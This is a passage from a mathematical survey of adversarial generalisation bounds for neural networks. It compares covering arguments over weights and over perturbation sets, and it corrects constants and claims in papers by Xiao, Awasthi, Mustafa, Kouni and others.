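There is no explicit factor of width or input dimension, although q₁ can contain a power of d, as M* did.

For ReLU networks with one hidden layer under ℓ∞ attack, Yin and colleagues used a semidefinite relaxation that Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang had developed to certify robustness. The attacker's effect on the output is at most a maximum over two sets of choices, the direction in which each pixel changes and whether each neuron is on or off. If we code each choice as +1 or −1, the quantity to maximise is a sum of products of pairs of choices, and its maximum is hard to compute. The relaxation replaces the table of products with a matrix P that has no negative eigenvalues and has diagonal entries of at most 1. Every set of choices gives such a matrix, so the maximum over all such P, which a computer can find in polynomial time, is at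 least as large as the original maximum.

As in the linear case, the relaxed penalty depends on the weights but not on the input, so it adds only a simple term to the 2017 bound of Bartlett and colleagues. If b₁ bounds the ℓ1 norm of the first matrix, b₂ bounds the sum of the Euclidean lengths of the second matrix's rows, and γ is the required margin, the added term is 2εb₁b₂/(γ√n). This term again has no explicit dependence on dimension, but the ℓ1 norm of a whole matrix can be very large. For the Gaussian matrix from the earlier comparison of norms, b₁ ≈ 25,000, so with ε = 8/255 and n = 50,000 the added term is about 7b₂/γ.

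In 2021 Gao and Wang proposed a third surrogate, the loss under the fast gradient sign method, which Xiao and colleagues describe as more meaningful than the earlier ones. This attack computes the gradient of the loss at x and moves every coordinate by ε in the direction that increases the loss. The resulting input lies in the perturbation set, so its loss cannot exceed the adversarial loss, but it may be much lower. In the two-neuron network with t = 0.5, x = 0.1 and ε = 0.5, the attack moves x to 0.6, where the output is −0.3. At −0.4, the other end of the perturbation set, the output is −0.6.

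### Why a surrogate bound need not bound the gap

Write ℓ̂ for a surrogate that is never smaller than the adversarial loss ℓ̃, and Ĥ for the class of surrogate losses. The standard theorem, applied to the surrogate, gives with high probability

expected ℓ̃ ≤ expected ℓ̂ ≤ training average of ℓ̂ + 2·Rad(Ĥ) + sampling error.

This is a genuine guarantee. If the surrogate loss is small on the training set and Rad(Ĥ) is small, the network is robust on new data. The robust generalisation gap, however, compares the expected adversarial loss with the training average of ℓ̃, not of ℓ̂. Subtracting that average gives

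gap ≤ 2·Rad(Ĥ) + training average of (ℓ̂ − ℓ̃) + sampling error.

The middle term measures how much the surrogate overstates the effect of the attack, and it need not shrink as n grows. In the extreme case, a surrogate that equals 1 for every network and every input bounds any loss between 0 and 1 from above, and its class has complexity zero, but it gives no information about the gap. Khim and Loh's bound in terms of the ordinary training loss has a similar term, which is proportional to ε and to a product of weight norms, with no factor of 1/√n.

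The gradient-sign surrogate fails in a different way. It is a lower bound on the adversarial loss, so an upper bound on its expected value does not give an upper bound on the expected adversarial loss. A network may resist the one-step attack on new images and still fail against a stronger attack.

Xiao and colleagues write that surrogate results cannot bound the robust generalisation gap. That is a fair statement about the gap, but it understates the value of the two upper surrogates, which certify robustness on new data when the surrogate training loss is low.

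### The general two-layer theorem

Awasthi and colleagues returned to the true adversarial loss. For a single ReLU neuron, the loss still has a closed form, because ReLU is non-decreasing and the attacker still shifts ⟨w, x⟩ by ε‖w‖_r*. The complexity is at most that of the ordinary linear class plus the same εWκ/(2√n). Training points with label +1 and ℓr norm at most ε drop out of the first term, since the attacker can always make the neuron output zero on them.

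For a full hidden layer, let

f(x) = u₁·ρ(⟨w₁, x⟩) + … + u_m·ρ(⟨w_m, x⟩),

where ρ(0) = 0 and ρ never increases the distance between two points. The limits are Λ on the sum of the absolute output weights and W on the ℓp norm of each hidden neuron's weight vector. Let R be the largest ℓr norm of any training input. The proof then gives

ARC ≤ (WΛκ(R + ε)/√n) · ( 1 + √( d(m + 1)·ln(36n) ) ),

where ARC refers to the worst-case margins. The theorem in the main text of the paper has ln 36 in place of ln(36n), but the proof in the appendix needs the sample size there. (The proof also counts d output weights where there are m. Correcting this turns d(m + 1) into m(d + 1), which hardly matters.) Xiao and colleagues restate the bound with a product of Frobenius limits in place of WΛ, which describes a different set of networks.

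The proof already uses a weight-space cover, with grids at resolution W/(2√n) on each hidden weight vector and Λ/(2√n) on the output weights. Each hidden vector needs at most (6√n)^d grid points by the volume bound, so the entropy is about md·ln(6√n). Massart's lemma turns this entropy into the square root in the theorem.

The grid also has to give a good approximation under attack, when f and its stand-in f̂ have different worst inputs. Let x* and x̂* be the inputs that minimise the margins of f and f̂, and take y = +1. Since x* minimises f, we have f(x*) ≤ f(x̂*), and therefore

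f(x*) − f̂(x̂*) ≤ f(x̂*) − f̂(x̂*).

The right-hand side compares two networks at the same input, so a finer grid makes it small. Exchanging the two networks bounds the difference in the other direction. Xiao and colleagues later named this device the intermediate adversarial example, but it appears in the 2020 proof for two layers.

The bound contains a factor of about √(md), even when the attack and weight norms match and κ = 1. The √d comes from counting weights, so choosing a different p does not remove it. A later method, which places a grid on the perturbation set, produces another √d for a separate reason. With 1,000 hidden neurons and CIFAR-10 inputs, the square root in the theorem is about 6,700. Dividing by √50,000 leaves a factor of about 30 in front of WΛ(R + ε), and reducing that factor to 1 would take about 66 million images.

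### The bound without an explicit width

Awasthi and colleagues called the dependence on the number of neurons problematic and proposed a way to remove it for ReLU networks. Their second theorem requires 1 < r < ∞, which excludes the ℓ∞ attacks common in image experiments. It also requires every training input to have ℓr norm at least ε, which guarantees that some best attack uses the full radius ε.

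For a given network, each training point at its worst perturbation leaves every hidden neuron on, off or exactly at zero. We put two points in the same group if they produce the same pattern. Let Π be the largest number of groups that any allowed network produces, and let C be the number of different groupings that arise as the weights range over all allowed values. The theorem is

ARC ≤ (WΛκ(D + ε)/√n) · C·√Π.

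For p = 2, D is the Euclidean length of the vector of each input coordinate's largest absolute value over the sample. The main text instead uses the norm of the largest single input, which can be smaller, but the proof supports only the version with D.

The same neurons are on for every point in a group, so the network acts as one linear function on that group. If no neuron is exactly at zero, the points also share a worst perturbation, up to a sign set by the label, and the linear argument applies to each group separately. The proof assumes a shared perturbation in every case, but the paper's formula for ℓ2 attacks depends on the individual point when some neurons are at zero, so this step needs a further argument.

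The new bound does not contain m or the √d of the general theorem, but Π and C can depend on m and d. Awasthi and colleagues bound Π only in a special case, with ℓ2 attacks, orthogonal hidden weight vectors and output weights all equal to 1. In that case, Π is at most m raised to a power of order 1/ε², so the estimate gets worse as the attacker gets weaker. They do not bound C, which may grow with the sample, so the theorem does not show that the complexity falls as n increases.

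## Covering the weights, and the price in width (2022–2026)

In their two-layer theorem, Awasthi and colleagues put a grid on the weights and compared two attacked networks at the same input. In a 2022 preprint, Xiao and colleagues extended both ideas to networks of any depth, and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* published a revised version in June 2026. Their theorem bounds the complexity of the true adversarial loss rather than a surrogate, but the bound contains a factor equal to the width because the cover must approximate every entry of every weight matrix.

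### One input for two attacked networks

Fix a training point (x, y), and let h₁(x′) and h₂(x′) be the losses of two networks when the attacker submits x′. Their adversarial losses are the maxima of h₁ and h₂ over B(x), which usually occur at different inputs, x₁ and x₂. The lemma of the intermediate adversarial example states that some single input x̄ in B(x) satisfies

|max h₁ − max h₂| ≤ |h₁(x̄) − h₂(x̄)|.

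The proof is the comparison that Awasthi and colleagues made for two layers. If h₁(x₁) ≥ h₂(x₂), then x̄ = x₁ works, because h₂(x₁) ≤ h₂(x₂) gives

0 ≤ h₁(x₁) − h₂(x₂) ≤ h₁(x₁) − h₂(x₁).

If h₂(x₂) is the larger maximum, x̄ = x₂ works in the same way.

The lemma is a familiar inequality in another form:

|max h₁ − max h₂| ≤ max |h₁ − h₂|.

The lemma implies this inequality, because the difference at x̄ is at most the largest difference. Conversely, the inequality implies that a suitable x̄ exists, because the input where |h₁ − h₂| is largest can serve as x̄. The lemma adds only that x̄ can be one of the two worst inputs, which the rest of the proof never uses. Xiao and colleagues assume that B(x) is compact so that the maxima exist, but with suprema the inequality holds without this assumption and for B(x) of any shape.

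For the earlier networks −|x| + 0.01x and −|x| − 0.01x, splitting the difference left a term of about 1.01. The lemma bounds the difference between their worst-case outputs by 0.01, the most that the two outputs can differ at any common input. (The attacker in that example minimises the output, but the lemma holds for minima too, since min f = −max(−f).)

### Swapping one layer at a time

The remaining step is to compare a network f with its stand-in f̂ at x̄. Since x̄ depends on all the weights of both networks, the comparison has to hold at every input the attacker can reach. Closeness of the weight matrices guarantees this, because if the Frobenius norm of W − Ŵ is at most δ, then Wz and Ŵz are within δ‖z‖ of each other for every vector z. A cover of the outputs WX on fixed data does not give this guarantee.

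Let layer j have m_j neurons, with m₀ = d, so that W_j is an m_j by m_(j−1) matrix. We assume its Frobenius norm is at most M_j. Let Ŵ_j be the matrix nearest to W_j in a cover of the allowed matrices at resolution δ_j. As before, the activation function φ satisfies φ(0) = 0 and never increases distances.

We now turn f into f̂ by replacing W₁ with Ŵ₁, then W₂ with Ŵ₂, and so on. Let f⁽ʲ⁾ be the network after j replacements, so that f⁽⁰⁾ = f and f⁽ᴸ⁾ = f̂. The total difference is the sum of the differences made by the individual swaps:

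f(x̄) − f̂(x̄) = Σⱼ [ f⁽ʲ⁻¹⁾(x̄) − f⁽ʲ⁾(x̄) ].

The two networks in the j-th term differ only in layer j. Both feed the same vector z into that layer, and its length is at most B̃·M₁⋯M_(j−1), where B̃ is the largest Euclidean length of any input the attacker can produce from the sample. The swap changes the layer's output by at most δ_j‖z‖. The later layers, which the two networks also share, can enlarge this change by at most M_(j+1)⋯M_L. Multiplying these factors and writing P for B̃·M₁⋯M_L gives

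|f(x̄) − f̂(x̄)| ≤ P · Σⱼ δ_j/M_j.

P is also an upper bound on the size of the network's output under attack. If every cover has a resolution of 1% of its norm limit, a ten-layer network and its stand-in differ by at most 10% of P.

Suppose that the slope of the loss never exceeds 1. Then the adversarial losses of f and f̂ differ by at most the same amount at every training point, so the stand-ins form a cover of the adversarial function class. Its size is the product of the sizes of the layers' covers. By the volume bound, the set of allowed matrices for layer j has a cover of at most (3M_j/δ_j) to the power m_j·m_(j−1), and taking logarithms gives

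ln N(τ) ≤ Σⱼ m_j·m_(j−1)·ln(3M_j/δ_j), where τ = P · Σⱼ δ_j/M_j.

This step also requires every Ŵ_j to satisfy the norm limit M_j, which holds because the construction behind the volume bound uses only points inside the ball.

### The theorem

Giving each layer an equal share of the error means setting δ_j = τM_j/(LP). All the logarithms are then equal, and with D = Σⱼ m_j·m_(j−1) for the number of weights,

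ln N(τ) ≤ D · ln(3LP/τ).

This is the first of the two growth rates discussed earlier, so Dudley's integral converges with the cut-off at zero. We may subtract the loss of the all-zero network from every function in the class, since subtracting a fixed function does not change the Rademacher complexity. The remaining functions have size at most P, and substituting τ = Pu gives

ARC ≤ (12P√D/√n) · ∫ from 0 to 1 of √(ln(3L/u)) du.

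By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the integral is at most √(1 + ln(3L)), which for two or more layers is at most 1.25·√(ln(3L)). Hence

ARC ≤ (15/√n) · B̃ · M₁⋯M_L · √(D·ln(3L)).

Xiao and colleagues print 24 where this calculation has 15. (Their appendix loses a factor of 2 in its last step, but the smaller constant shows that the theorem is true as printed.) If m is the largest of the layer sizes m₀, …, m_L, then D is at most Lm², and the bound is of order

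B̃·m·√(L log L)·M₁⋯M_L/√n.

Covering the weights gives a bound that depends less on depth than the 2017 bound of Bartlett and colleagues, which has a factor of at least L^(3/2). In the 2017 bound, entropy grows like the inverse square of the resolution, so dividing the permitted error among L layers multiplies each layer's entropy by L². When the weights are covered, the resolution appears only inside a logarithm, so the same division adds ln L to that logarithm.

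The paper's summary of the theorem replaces B̃ with B + ε, which is correct for ℓp attacks with p ≤ 2. For larger p, the full statement includes a factor of d^(1/2 − 1/p), which is √d for ℓ∞ attacks. A second version of the theorem avoids this factor by using M_j to bound the sum of absolute weights entering any one neuron, and measuring inputs and layer outputs by their largest coordinate. If pixel values lie between 0 and 1, an ℓ∞ attacker can raise the largest coordinate to at most 1 + ε, whatever the dimension. The number of weights D stays in the bound because each row of the weight matrix still needs its own cover in m_(j−1) dimensions.

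For multiclass classification, Xiao and colleagues use a loss that falls linearly from 1 to 0 as the margin rises from 0 to γ. Moving the score vector by a distance d changes this loss by at most 2d/γ, so the constant in the theorem becomes 48/γ. The number of classes affects the bound through the last layer's size and norm limit but, as in the 2017 bound, does not appear as a separate factor.

The paper describes its two-layer result as strictly tighter than that of Awasthi and colleagues, but this comparison assumes that both theorems limit the same norms. Dudley's integral does remove a factor of √(ln(36n)), about 3.8 for 50,000 images, which came from using a single fine cover. However, Awasthi and colleagues limit the weight vector of each hidden neuron separately, and m vectors of length 1 form a matrix of Frobenius norm √m. For their class of networks, the newer bound can therefore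 include an extra factor of √m, which is larger than the factor removed when the layer is wide.

### Where the width comes from

The volume bound counts each of the m² weights in a layer as a free dimension, and the factor m is the square root of that number. For a network with 3,072 inputs, two hidden layers of 1,000 neurons and one output, the number of weights D is about 4.07 million and √D is about 2,000. Three quarters of these weights are in the first layer, where their number is proportional to the input dimension d. The width m in the theorem is at least d because its definition includes the input layer.

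A better counting argument would not reduce the exponent, because the lower bound from comparing volumes has the same one. The cover is large because it must contain a matrix that approximates W_j on every possible input, whereas the 2017 construction only has to approximate W_j on n known inputs.

The count does depend on which matrices the class allows. Suppose that the limit is on the entrywise ℓ1 norm, and call it a. Maurey's lemma with the identity matrix in place of the data then covers the set of weight matrices itself, in Frobenius distance, with entropy at most

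⌈a²/δ²⌉ · ln(2·m_j·m_(j−1)).

The size of the matrix now appears only in the logarithm, and the cover still works for every input. Under a Frobenius limit of M, the size also appears outside the logarithm, because the ℓ1 norm can be as large as M times the square root of the number of entries. *Bridging the Gap*, by Xiao and colleagues, states that Maurey's lemma cannot bound a weight cover, which is true for Frobenius limits but not in general.

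*Robust Feature Learning for Multi-Index Models in High Dimensions* (2024) gives an example with an attacker. Only the network's second-layer weights vary in the second phase of training. The analysis covers these weights using Maurey's lemma, then extends the cover to the adversarial losses by relating them to ordinary losses. *Bridging the Gap* limits ℓ1 norms to try to remove the width factor for deep networks.

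### Frobenius and spectral norms

The journal version of the theorem multiplies Frobenius norms, each of which can be up to √m times the spectral norm of the same matrix. In 2024, however, Xiao and colleagues restated their earlier bound with operator norms, a stronger version that requires only a small change to the proof.

The swapping argument uses a norm for two purposes, to limit how much a matrix can enlarge a vector and to measure the distance between W_j and Ŵ_j. The spectral norm serves both, since ‖Wz‖ is at most the spectral norm of W times ‖z‖. The volume bound holds for a ball in any norm, as long as distances are in that norm too. So the matrices with spectral norm at most s_j have a cover of at most (3s_j/δ_j)^(m_j·m_(j−1)) members in spectral distance, with the same exponent as before. Every later step goes through with s_j in place of M_j:

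ARC ≤ (15/√n) · B̃ · s₁⋯s_L · √(D·ln(3L)).

For any network, this bound is never larger than the Frobenius version. With two layers like the earlier 1,000 by 1,000 Gaussian matrix, it is about 250 times smaller. An output layer with a single neuron does not contribute to the reduction, because the two norms of a single row are equal.

Xiao and colleagues call their bound's dependence on network size comparable to that of the 2017 bound, because the 2017 factor built from norm ratios can be as large as L^(3/2)·m. But their theorem multiplies Frobenius norms, while the 2017 bound multiplies spectral norms, so the remaining factors can be compared fairly only by using the spectral version of the theorem.

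With that change, the width penalty depends on the weights. For the Gaussian matrix, the ratio of a layer's (2,1) norm to its spectral norm is about 500, half the width, so a network of such layers has a 2017 factor of about L^(3/2)·m/2. For deep networks, the weight-space factor √(D·ln(3L)) is no larger. The full penalty of m applies to networks whose norm ratios stay small as they grow, such as those with only a few active neurons per layer.

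### Moving the norms into the logarithm

The product of norms in front of the bound comes from running Dudley's integral up to P, the largest possible output. A loss between 0 and 1 has size at most 1, however, so the integral can stop there. For P ≥ 1, the same entropy then gives

ARC ≤ 12 · √( D·(1 + ln(3LP)) / n ).

The product of norms is now inside a logarithm. For three layers and P equal to a million, the factor multiplying √(D/n) is about 50, compared with about 22 million in the theorem. The bound still grows with width and is still useless for a network with more weights than training points, but it is much smaller than the published bound for networks with large norms. Its dependence on depth is slightly worse, because ln P is itself a sum over layers.

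### Classes with fewer free weights

If the cover's size depends on the number of free weights, restricting the weights should shrink the cover. Xiao and colleagues note that for matrices of rank at most r, the factor m falls to √(rm).

A matrix of rank r and spectral norm at most s factors as W = AC, where A has r columns, C has r rows, and each has spectral norm at most √s. (The singular value decomposition gives such factors if we divide each singular value evenly between them.) We cover the allowed A and C separately at resolution δ/(2√s). Then

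‖AC − ÂĈ‖ ≤ ‖A − Â‖·‖C‖ + ‖Â‖·‖C − Ĉ‖ ≤ δ/2 + δ/2 = δ,

so the products ÂĈ cover the matrices W. The entropy for layer j is at most r·(m_j + m_(j−1))·ln(6s_j/δ_j). For a square layer of width 1,000 and rank 10, the count of dimensions drops from a million to 20,000, and its square root drops from 1,000 to about 141. A factor of √m remains even for rank 1, since specifying a single direction in m dimensions takes about m numbers.

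*Adversarial Learning on Robustness and Generative Models*, Gao's doctoral thesis at Purdue University, uses rank limits differently. Gao observes that a network with limits on the spectral norms and ranks of its matrices is a shallow network followed by a Lipschitz function of only a few variables. That function belongs to the same Lipschitz class however many layers produce it, so the bound does not depend explicitly on depth. The bound also improves the dependence on width. It probably shrinks more slowly than 1/√n in the sample size n, because the entropy of Lipschitz functions of more than two variables grows too fast for that rate. The result concerns ℓ∞ attacks by the fast gradient sign method, so it bounds the complexity of a surrogate loss that can be smaller than the adversarial loss.

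Convolutional structure can tighten the bound more than low rank does. Xiao and colleagues remark that their bounds extend to convolutional networks, and the volume argument gives the size of the possible improvement. A layer with 3 by 3 filters, 64 input channels and 64 output channels on a 32 by 32 image is a linear map between spaces of 65,536 dimensions. Its matrix has 4.3 billion entries but only 36,864 free weights, because the same filters act at every position. The possible matrices form a 36,864-dimensional subspace, and the volume bound applies within it in spectral norm, so the layer contributes about 192 to the square root instead of 65,536.

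Another option is to limit how far training may move the weights. Li and Telgarsky (2023), in *On Achieving Optimal Adversarial Test Error*, study ReLU networks with one hidden layer whose weights stay close to their random starting values. Such a network is nearly linear in its weights, and a covering argument gives a complexity bound proportional to the distance moved and to 1/√n. The attack adds a term that depends on the width and in the worst case grows like the fourth root of the attack's Euclidean radius, so a radius of 0.01 contributes about 0.32 before constants. The theory assumes a perfect attack and early stopping, so it describes a phase of training with little overfitting, before the large robust generalisation gaps appear.

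### Unfolding networks

*Adversarial Generalization of Unfolding (Model-based) Networks* (Kouni, 2025) applies a weight-space cover to a different kind of network, used for compressed sensing. The task is to recover a signal from fewer noisy measurements than it has coordinates. A classical algorithm does this by repeating one update many times, and an unfolding network turns each repetition into a layer with learned parameters. Kouni's network, ADMM-DAD, learns a single N × d matrix W shared by all L layers, where d is the signal's dimension and N > d. W transforms the signal into a representation that should be sparse.

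Kouni considers ℓ2-bounded fast gradient attacks on the measurements. The proof shows directly that the attacked output is Lipschitz in W, because the intermediate adversarial example requires each attacked input to be a true maximiser, which a single gradient step rarely finds. This requires the attack to change gradually with the weights. The attack moves the measurements by ε in the direction of the loss gradient, and that direction can change abruptly where the gradient is close to zero. The theorem therefore assumes that the gradient's length never falls below some κ > 0, and 1/κ² appears in the Lipschitz constant. In this respect the surrogate is harder to cover than the true adversarial loss, which needs no such assumption.

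Let Λ be the Lipschitz constant and √β the limit on the spectral norm of W. The volume bound gives a cover of at most

(1 + 2√β·Λ/t)^(Nd)

members, where t is the resolution in Frobenius norm over the whole sample. Sharing one matrix keeps the exponent at Nd for any depth. The constant Λ grows exponentially with L and linearly with ε, but it enters the entropy only through its logarithm.

Kouni summarises the resulting bound as growing like √(N·L·log(1 + ε)/n), with d held constant. This cannot be quite right, because it would give no generalisation gap at ε = 0. The logarithm of a constant of the form c^L·(1 + ε) is L·ln c + ln(1 + ε), so the rate should be closer to √(N·(L + log(1 + ε))/n).

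Kouni also presents the result as tighter than earlier bounds, which contain a product of spectral norms. Much of the difference comes from assuming that the network's outputs stay below a fixed constant, rather than from unfolding. Dudley's integral then stops at that constant and the norms move into the logarithm, as they did above for ordinary networks with bounded losses.

In the experiments, the network reconstructed greyscale CIFAR-10 and SVHN images from a quarter as many measurements as pixels. With ten layers and N = 10d on CIFAR-10, the gap between training and test error under attack rose from 0.000018 at ε = 0.01 to 0.000116 at ε = 1, a factor of 6.4. Kouni reads this as confirming the predicted rate, but raising ε a hundredfold adds at most ln 100 ≈ 4.6 to the logarithm in the theorem, and the bound can grow by a factor of at most 2.4. The bound is also far above the measured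 gaps, because W has about 10.5 million entries and with 50,000 images √(Nd/n) is already about 14. Both clean and attacked test errors fell as N increased. This does not contradict the theorem, which concerns the gap, but a bound that grows like √N does not explain it.

### Competing claims to be first

Xiao and colleagues describe their theorem as the first bound on the adversarial Rademacher complexity of deep networks. Mustafa and colleagues, in a paper also from 2022, claim the first bound on the true adversarial loss of such networks. In *Bridging the Gap*, Xiao and colleagues write that their preprint came before Mustafa and colleagues' paper. But the journal received the manuscript in April 2023 and published it three years later, so Mustafa and colleagues were first in print.

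Others had used covers for adversarial generalisation before either group. Li and Telgarsky list covering arguments by Tu and colleagues and by Balda and colleagues, both from 2019, and the 2020 work of Awasthi and colleagues. Xiao and colleagues' table of earlier attempts includes only the work of Awasthi and colleagues. The two 2022 results differ mainly in what they cover. Mustafa and colleagues put the finite grid on the attacker's perturbations, which gives a fixed data set to which the 2017 methods apply again.

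## Covering the perturbation set, and the price in input dimension (2022)

The 2017 construction of Bartlett and colleagues works on a sample of any size, as long as the sample is fixed before the weights. An attacker violates this condition by choosing inputs that depend on the weights. Mustafa, Lei and Kloft (2022), in *On the Generalization Analysis of Adversarial Learning*, restore it by adding to the training set a finite number of the perturbed inputs the attacker could produce from each example. Every network then faces the same enlarged data set, and the proof no longer has to handle the maximum over perturbations. Because the enlarged set is extremely large, the proof needs covers whose entropy grows very slowly with the number of data points.

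### Replacing the maximum with more data

We describe each attack by a parameter q from a set Q and write A(x, q) for the altered input. For an additive attack, q is the perturbation and A(x, q) = x + q. For a rotation, q describes the rotation and has far fewer coordinates than the image.

For a given network, let hᵢ(q) be the loss on training example i when the attacker applies q. The adversarial loss on that example is the maximum of hᵢ over Q. We assume that some constant λ satisfies

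|hᵢ(q) − hᵢ(q′)| ≤ λ‖q − q′‖

for every network in the class, every example and every pair of parameters. Now choose a finite grid G inside Q such that every q is within τ/(2λ) of a grid point. The enlarged sample consists of all the altered inputs A(xᵢ, g), each with its original label yᵢ, which makes n·|G| points.

Let N∞ be the covering number when the distance between two functions is their largest difference at any sample point. The gridding lemma states that

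N∞(τ) for H̃ on the n training points ≤ N∞(τ/2) for H on the n·|G| enlarged points.

Mustafa and colleagues prove this in two steps, using covers for the whole functions q ↦ hᵢ(q), but a direct proof is shorter. We start with a cover of H on the enlarged sample at resolution τ/2. For any network, some member c of this cover satisfies |hᵢ(g) − cᵢ(g)| ≤ τ/2 for every example i and grid point g. We then use the largest value of cᵢ(g) over the grid points to approximate the adversarial loss on example i.

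Two errors separate this stand-in from the true adversarial loss. Restricting the attacker to the grid lowers the maximum by at most λ·τ/(2λ) = τ/2, since some grid point lies within τ/(2λ) of the worst q. Replacing hᵢ by cᵢ on the grid changes the maximum by at most another τ/2, by the same inequality for differences of maxima that underlies the intermediate adversarial example. The total error is therefore at most τ. Each member of the original cover supplies only one stand-in, so the covering number does not increase.

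In the earlier counterexample, the networks were −|x| + t·x, the training input was 0 and the attack radius was 0.5. The worst input jumped from −0.5 to +0.5 when t changed sign. A grid of the five points −0.5, −0.25, 0, 0.25 and 0.5 puts every allowed perturbation within 0.125 of a grid point. For |t| ≤ 0.01, the lowest output on the grid is therefore within 0.13 of the lowest output over all allowed perturbations. The worst input still jumps, but the data set now includes both −0.5 and +0.5 for every network.

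### Why the cover must hold at every point

Covers in earlier sections measured distance by the root mean square over the sample. The enlarged sample needs a bound on the error at every point, because an attacker looks for the one grid point where the loss is largest. Suppose each image has 10,000 grid points, and a stand-in is wrong by 1 at one of them and exact at the rest. Its root-mean-square error is only 0.01, but its estimate of the adversarial loss may be wrong by 1 on every image.

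In *Bridging the Gap*, Xiao and colleagues restate the lemma with Euclidean distance on both sides. If distances are sums rather than averages, that version works with a grid finer by a factor of √n. However, the 2017 entropy bound contains the squared Frobenius norm of the data matrix, which grows in proportion to the number of columns. Even two values per coordinate give 2^3,072 altered copies of a CIFAR-10 image, a number with 925 digits, and the entropy bound would grow by about that factor. The original lemma avoids this by using the largest error.

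Bounding the largest error over many points costs surprisingly little. To see why, consider linear functions ⟨w, x⟩ with ‖w‖₁ = a, on T inputs whose coordinates are at most b in absolute value. As in Maurey's lemma, we draw k coordinates at random, choosing coordinate j with probability |wⱼ|/a, and average the values a·sign(wⱼ)·xⱼ. The average has expectation ⟨w, x⟩, and each draw is between −ab and ab. By Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds the chance that an average of independent bounded draws is far from its expectation, the error at a given input exceeds τ with probability at most

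2·exp(−kτ²/(2a²b²)).

The chance of such an error at any of the T inputs is at most T times this. It falls below 1 once k exceeds 2a²b²·ln(2T)/τ², and then at least one selection of k coordinates is accurate at all T inputs. There are at most (2d)^k selections, so the entropy is about

(2a²b²/τ²) · ln(2T) · ln(2d).

Squaring the number of inputs therefore only about doubles the entropy.

A theorem that Tong Zhang proved in 2002 gives a similar result for Euclidean norms. Ledent, Mustafa and colleagues (2019), in *Norm-based generalisation bounds for multi-class convolutional neural networks*, state it as follows. If ‖w‖₂ ≤ a and no input is longer than b, then

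ln N∞(τ) ≤ (36a²b²/τ²) · log₂(8abT/τ + 6T + 1).

The input dimension does not appear in the result. Ledent and colleagues call the proof obscure and note that an easier argument gives the same result with the logarithm squared. The cover depends on the T inputs, which must be known in advance. The grid meets this requirement because it fixes all of them before training.

### What the grid costs

For an ℓ∞ attack with radius ε, the set Q is a cube in d dimensions. By the volume bound, a grid with the required spacing needs at most (6ελ/τ)^d points. The enlarged sample then has T = n·(6ελ/τ)^d points, and

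ln T = ln n + d·ln(6ελ/τ).

This logarithm multiplies an entropy of the form R²/τ². Dudley's integral takes the square root of the product, which leaves a factor of roughly √d in the bound on the gap. For CIFAR-10, two values per coordinate contribute 3,072·ln 2 ≈ 2,129 to ln T, while the 50,000 images contribute about 11.

The spacing of the grid matters much less than its dimension. Suppose λ = 500, ε = 8/255 and the required resolution is τ = 1/n with n = 50,000. The square root of d·ln(6ελ/τ) is then about 217, and doubling λ raises it only to about 222. Xiao and colleagues object that the method requires λ, the Lipschitz constant of the loss with respect to the perturbation, but a crude upper bound is good enough because λ has so little effect.

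The grid factor also appears where it is unnecessary. For a linear classifier with ℓ2 limits on both the weights and the attack, the closed-form analysis gave a complexity with no dependence on d, but the gridding argument gives √d. A better choice of grid does not remove this dependence. Under an ℓ∞ attack, a linear function attains its extreme values at corners of the cube, so a grid of the corners alone would reproduce the maximum exactly, but there are 2^d corners, which still gives a factor of √(d·ln 2). Mustafa and colleagues acknowledge that the earlier bounds are better for linear classifiers under ℓp attacks when the number of classes is below √d.

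### The bound for deep networks

The layer-by-layer construction from 2017 also works on the enlarged sample, but the error must now stay small at each of the T points.

Consider a layer with m neurons whose inputs have length at most b. Let aᵢ be the length of the weight vector entering neuron i. If we allow neuron i an error of τᵢ, the vector of m outputs has a Euclidean error of at most τ whenever τ₁² + … + τ_m² = τ². Apart from a constant and a logarithm, Zhang's theorem gives a total entropy of

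b² · Σᵢ aᵢ²/τᵢ².

The best division sets τᵢ² proportional to aᵢ, and the sum becomes a²b²/τ² with a = a₁ + … + a_m. This a is the (2,1) norm. The lengths aᵢ vary from one matrix to another, so Ledent and colleagues also cover the possible ways of dividing a among the neurons. Their final bound for the layer is

ln N∞(τ) ≤ (64a²b²/τ²) · log₂((8ab/τ + 7)·m·T).

The layers then combine as before, with B̃ limiting the length of the inputs. Let s_l limit the spectral norm of layer l, except that in the last layer s_L limits the length of each row. The loss is the margin loss with required margin γ, which changes by at most 2/γ times the largest change in any class score. If each of the L layers receives an equal share of the permitted error, the total entropy is at most

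(C·L²·B̃²/(γ²τ²)) · (s₁⋯s_L)² · Σ_l (a_l/s_l)² · [ ln(nV) + d·ln(6ελ/τ) ],

where C is a constant and V is a polynomial in the widths, the norms and 1/τ.

It remains to find λ. Let c₁ limit the sum of absolute weights entering any first-layer neuron, and let m₁ be the number of such neurons. Changing every input coordinate by at most t changes each neuron's input by at most c₁t, and the whole vector of these inputs by at most c₁t√m₁ in Euclidean length. The remaining layers stretch this by at most s₂⋯s_L, so

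λ = (2/γ) · c₁ · √m₁ · s₂⋯s_L.

(The paper divides by γ a second time when it inserts λ into the logarithm, which its own proof does not require.)

Dudley's integral with cut-off 1/n completes the proof. With probability at least 1 − δ, every network in the class has a robust generalisation gap of at most

(C·L·B̃/(γ√n)) · s₁⋯s_L · √(Σ_l (a_l/s_l)²) · ln(n) · √( ln(nV) + d·ln(6ελn) )

plus 8/n + 3√(ln(2/δ)/(2n)). Here C is another constant, and V takes its value at τ = 1/n.

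The dimension d enters this formula through the grid, which puts it under the final square root. It can also enter through B̃, which can contain √d because of the norm mismatch that already appeared for linear classifiers. For an ℓ2 attack, only the grid factor remains. Even an ℓ∞ attack of radius 8/255 lengthens a typical CIFAR-10 image only slightly, so nearly all of the penalty in practice comes from the grid.

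Xiao and colleagues read the extra factor as at least √(Ld). The √L comes from ln λ, which contains the sum of the logarithms of the spectral limits. The √L factor appears if these limits stay above a fixed number greater than 1, but if they are all exactly 1, the sum is zero at any depth.

The factor L·√(Σ(a_l/s_l)²) is also larger than it needs to be. Dividing the error among the layers as Bartlett and colleagues did replaces it with (Σ(a_l/s_l)^(2/3))^(3/2). The two factors are equal when every layer has the same norm ratio a_l/s_l, but the second is smaller by a factor of nearly L when one layer's ratio is much larger than the others.

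### Frobenius or (2,1) norm?

The paper defines a_l inconsistently. In the main text, a_l bounds the Frobenius norm of every layer. In the appendix, the covering lemma taken from Ledent and colleagues uses the (2,1) norm for every layer except the last, where it uses the Frobenius norm. The choice matters a lot because, for the Gaussian matrix from the earlier examples, the Frobenius norm is about 32 and the (2,1) norm is about 1,000.

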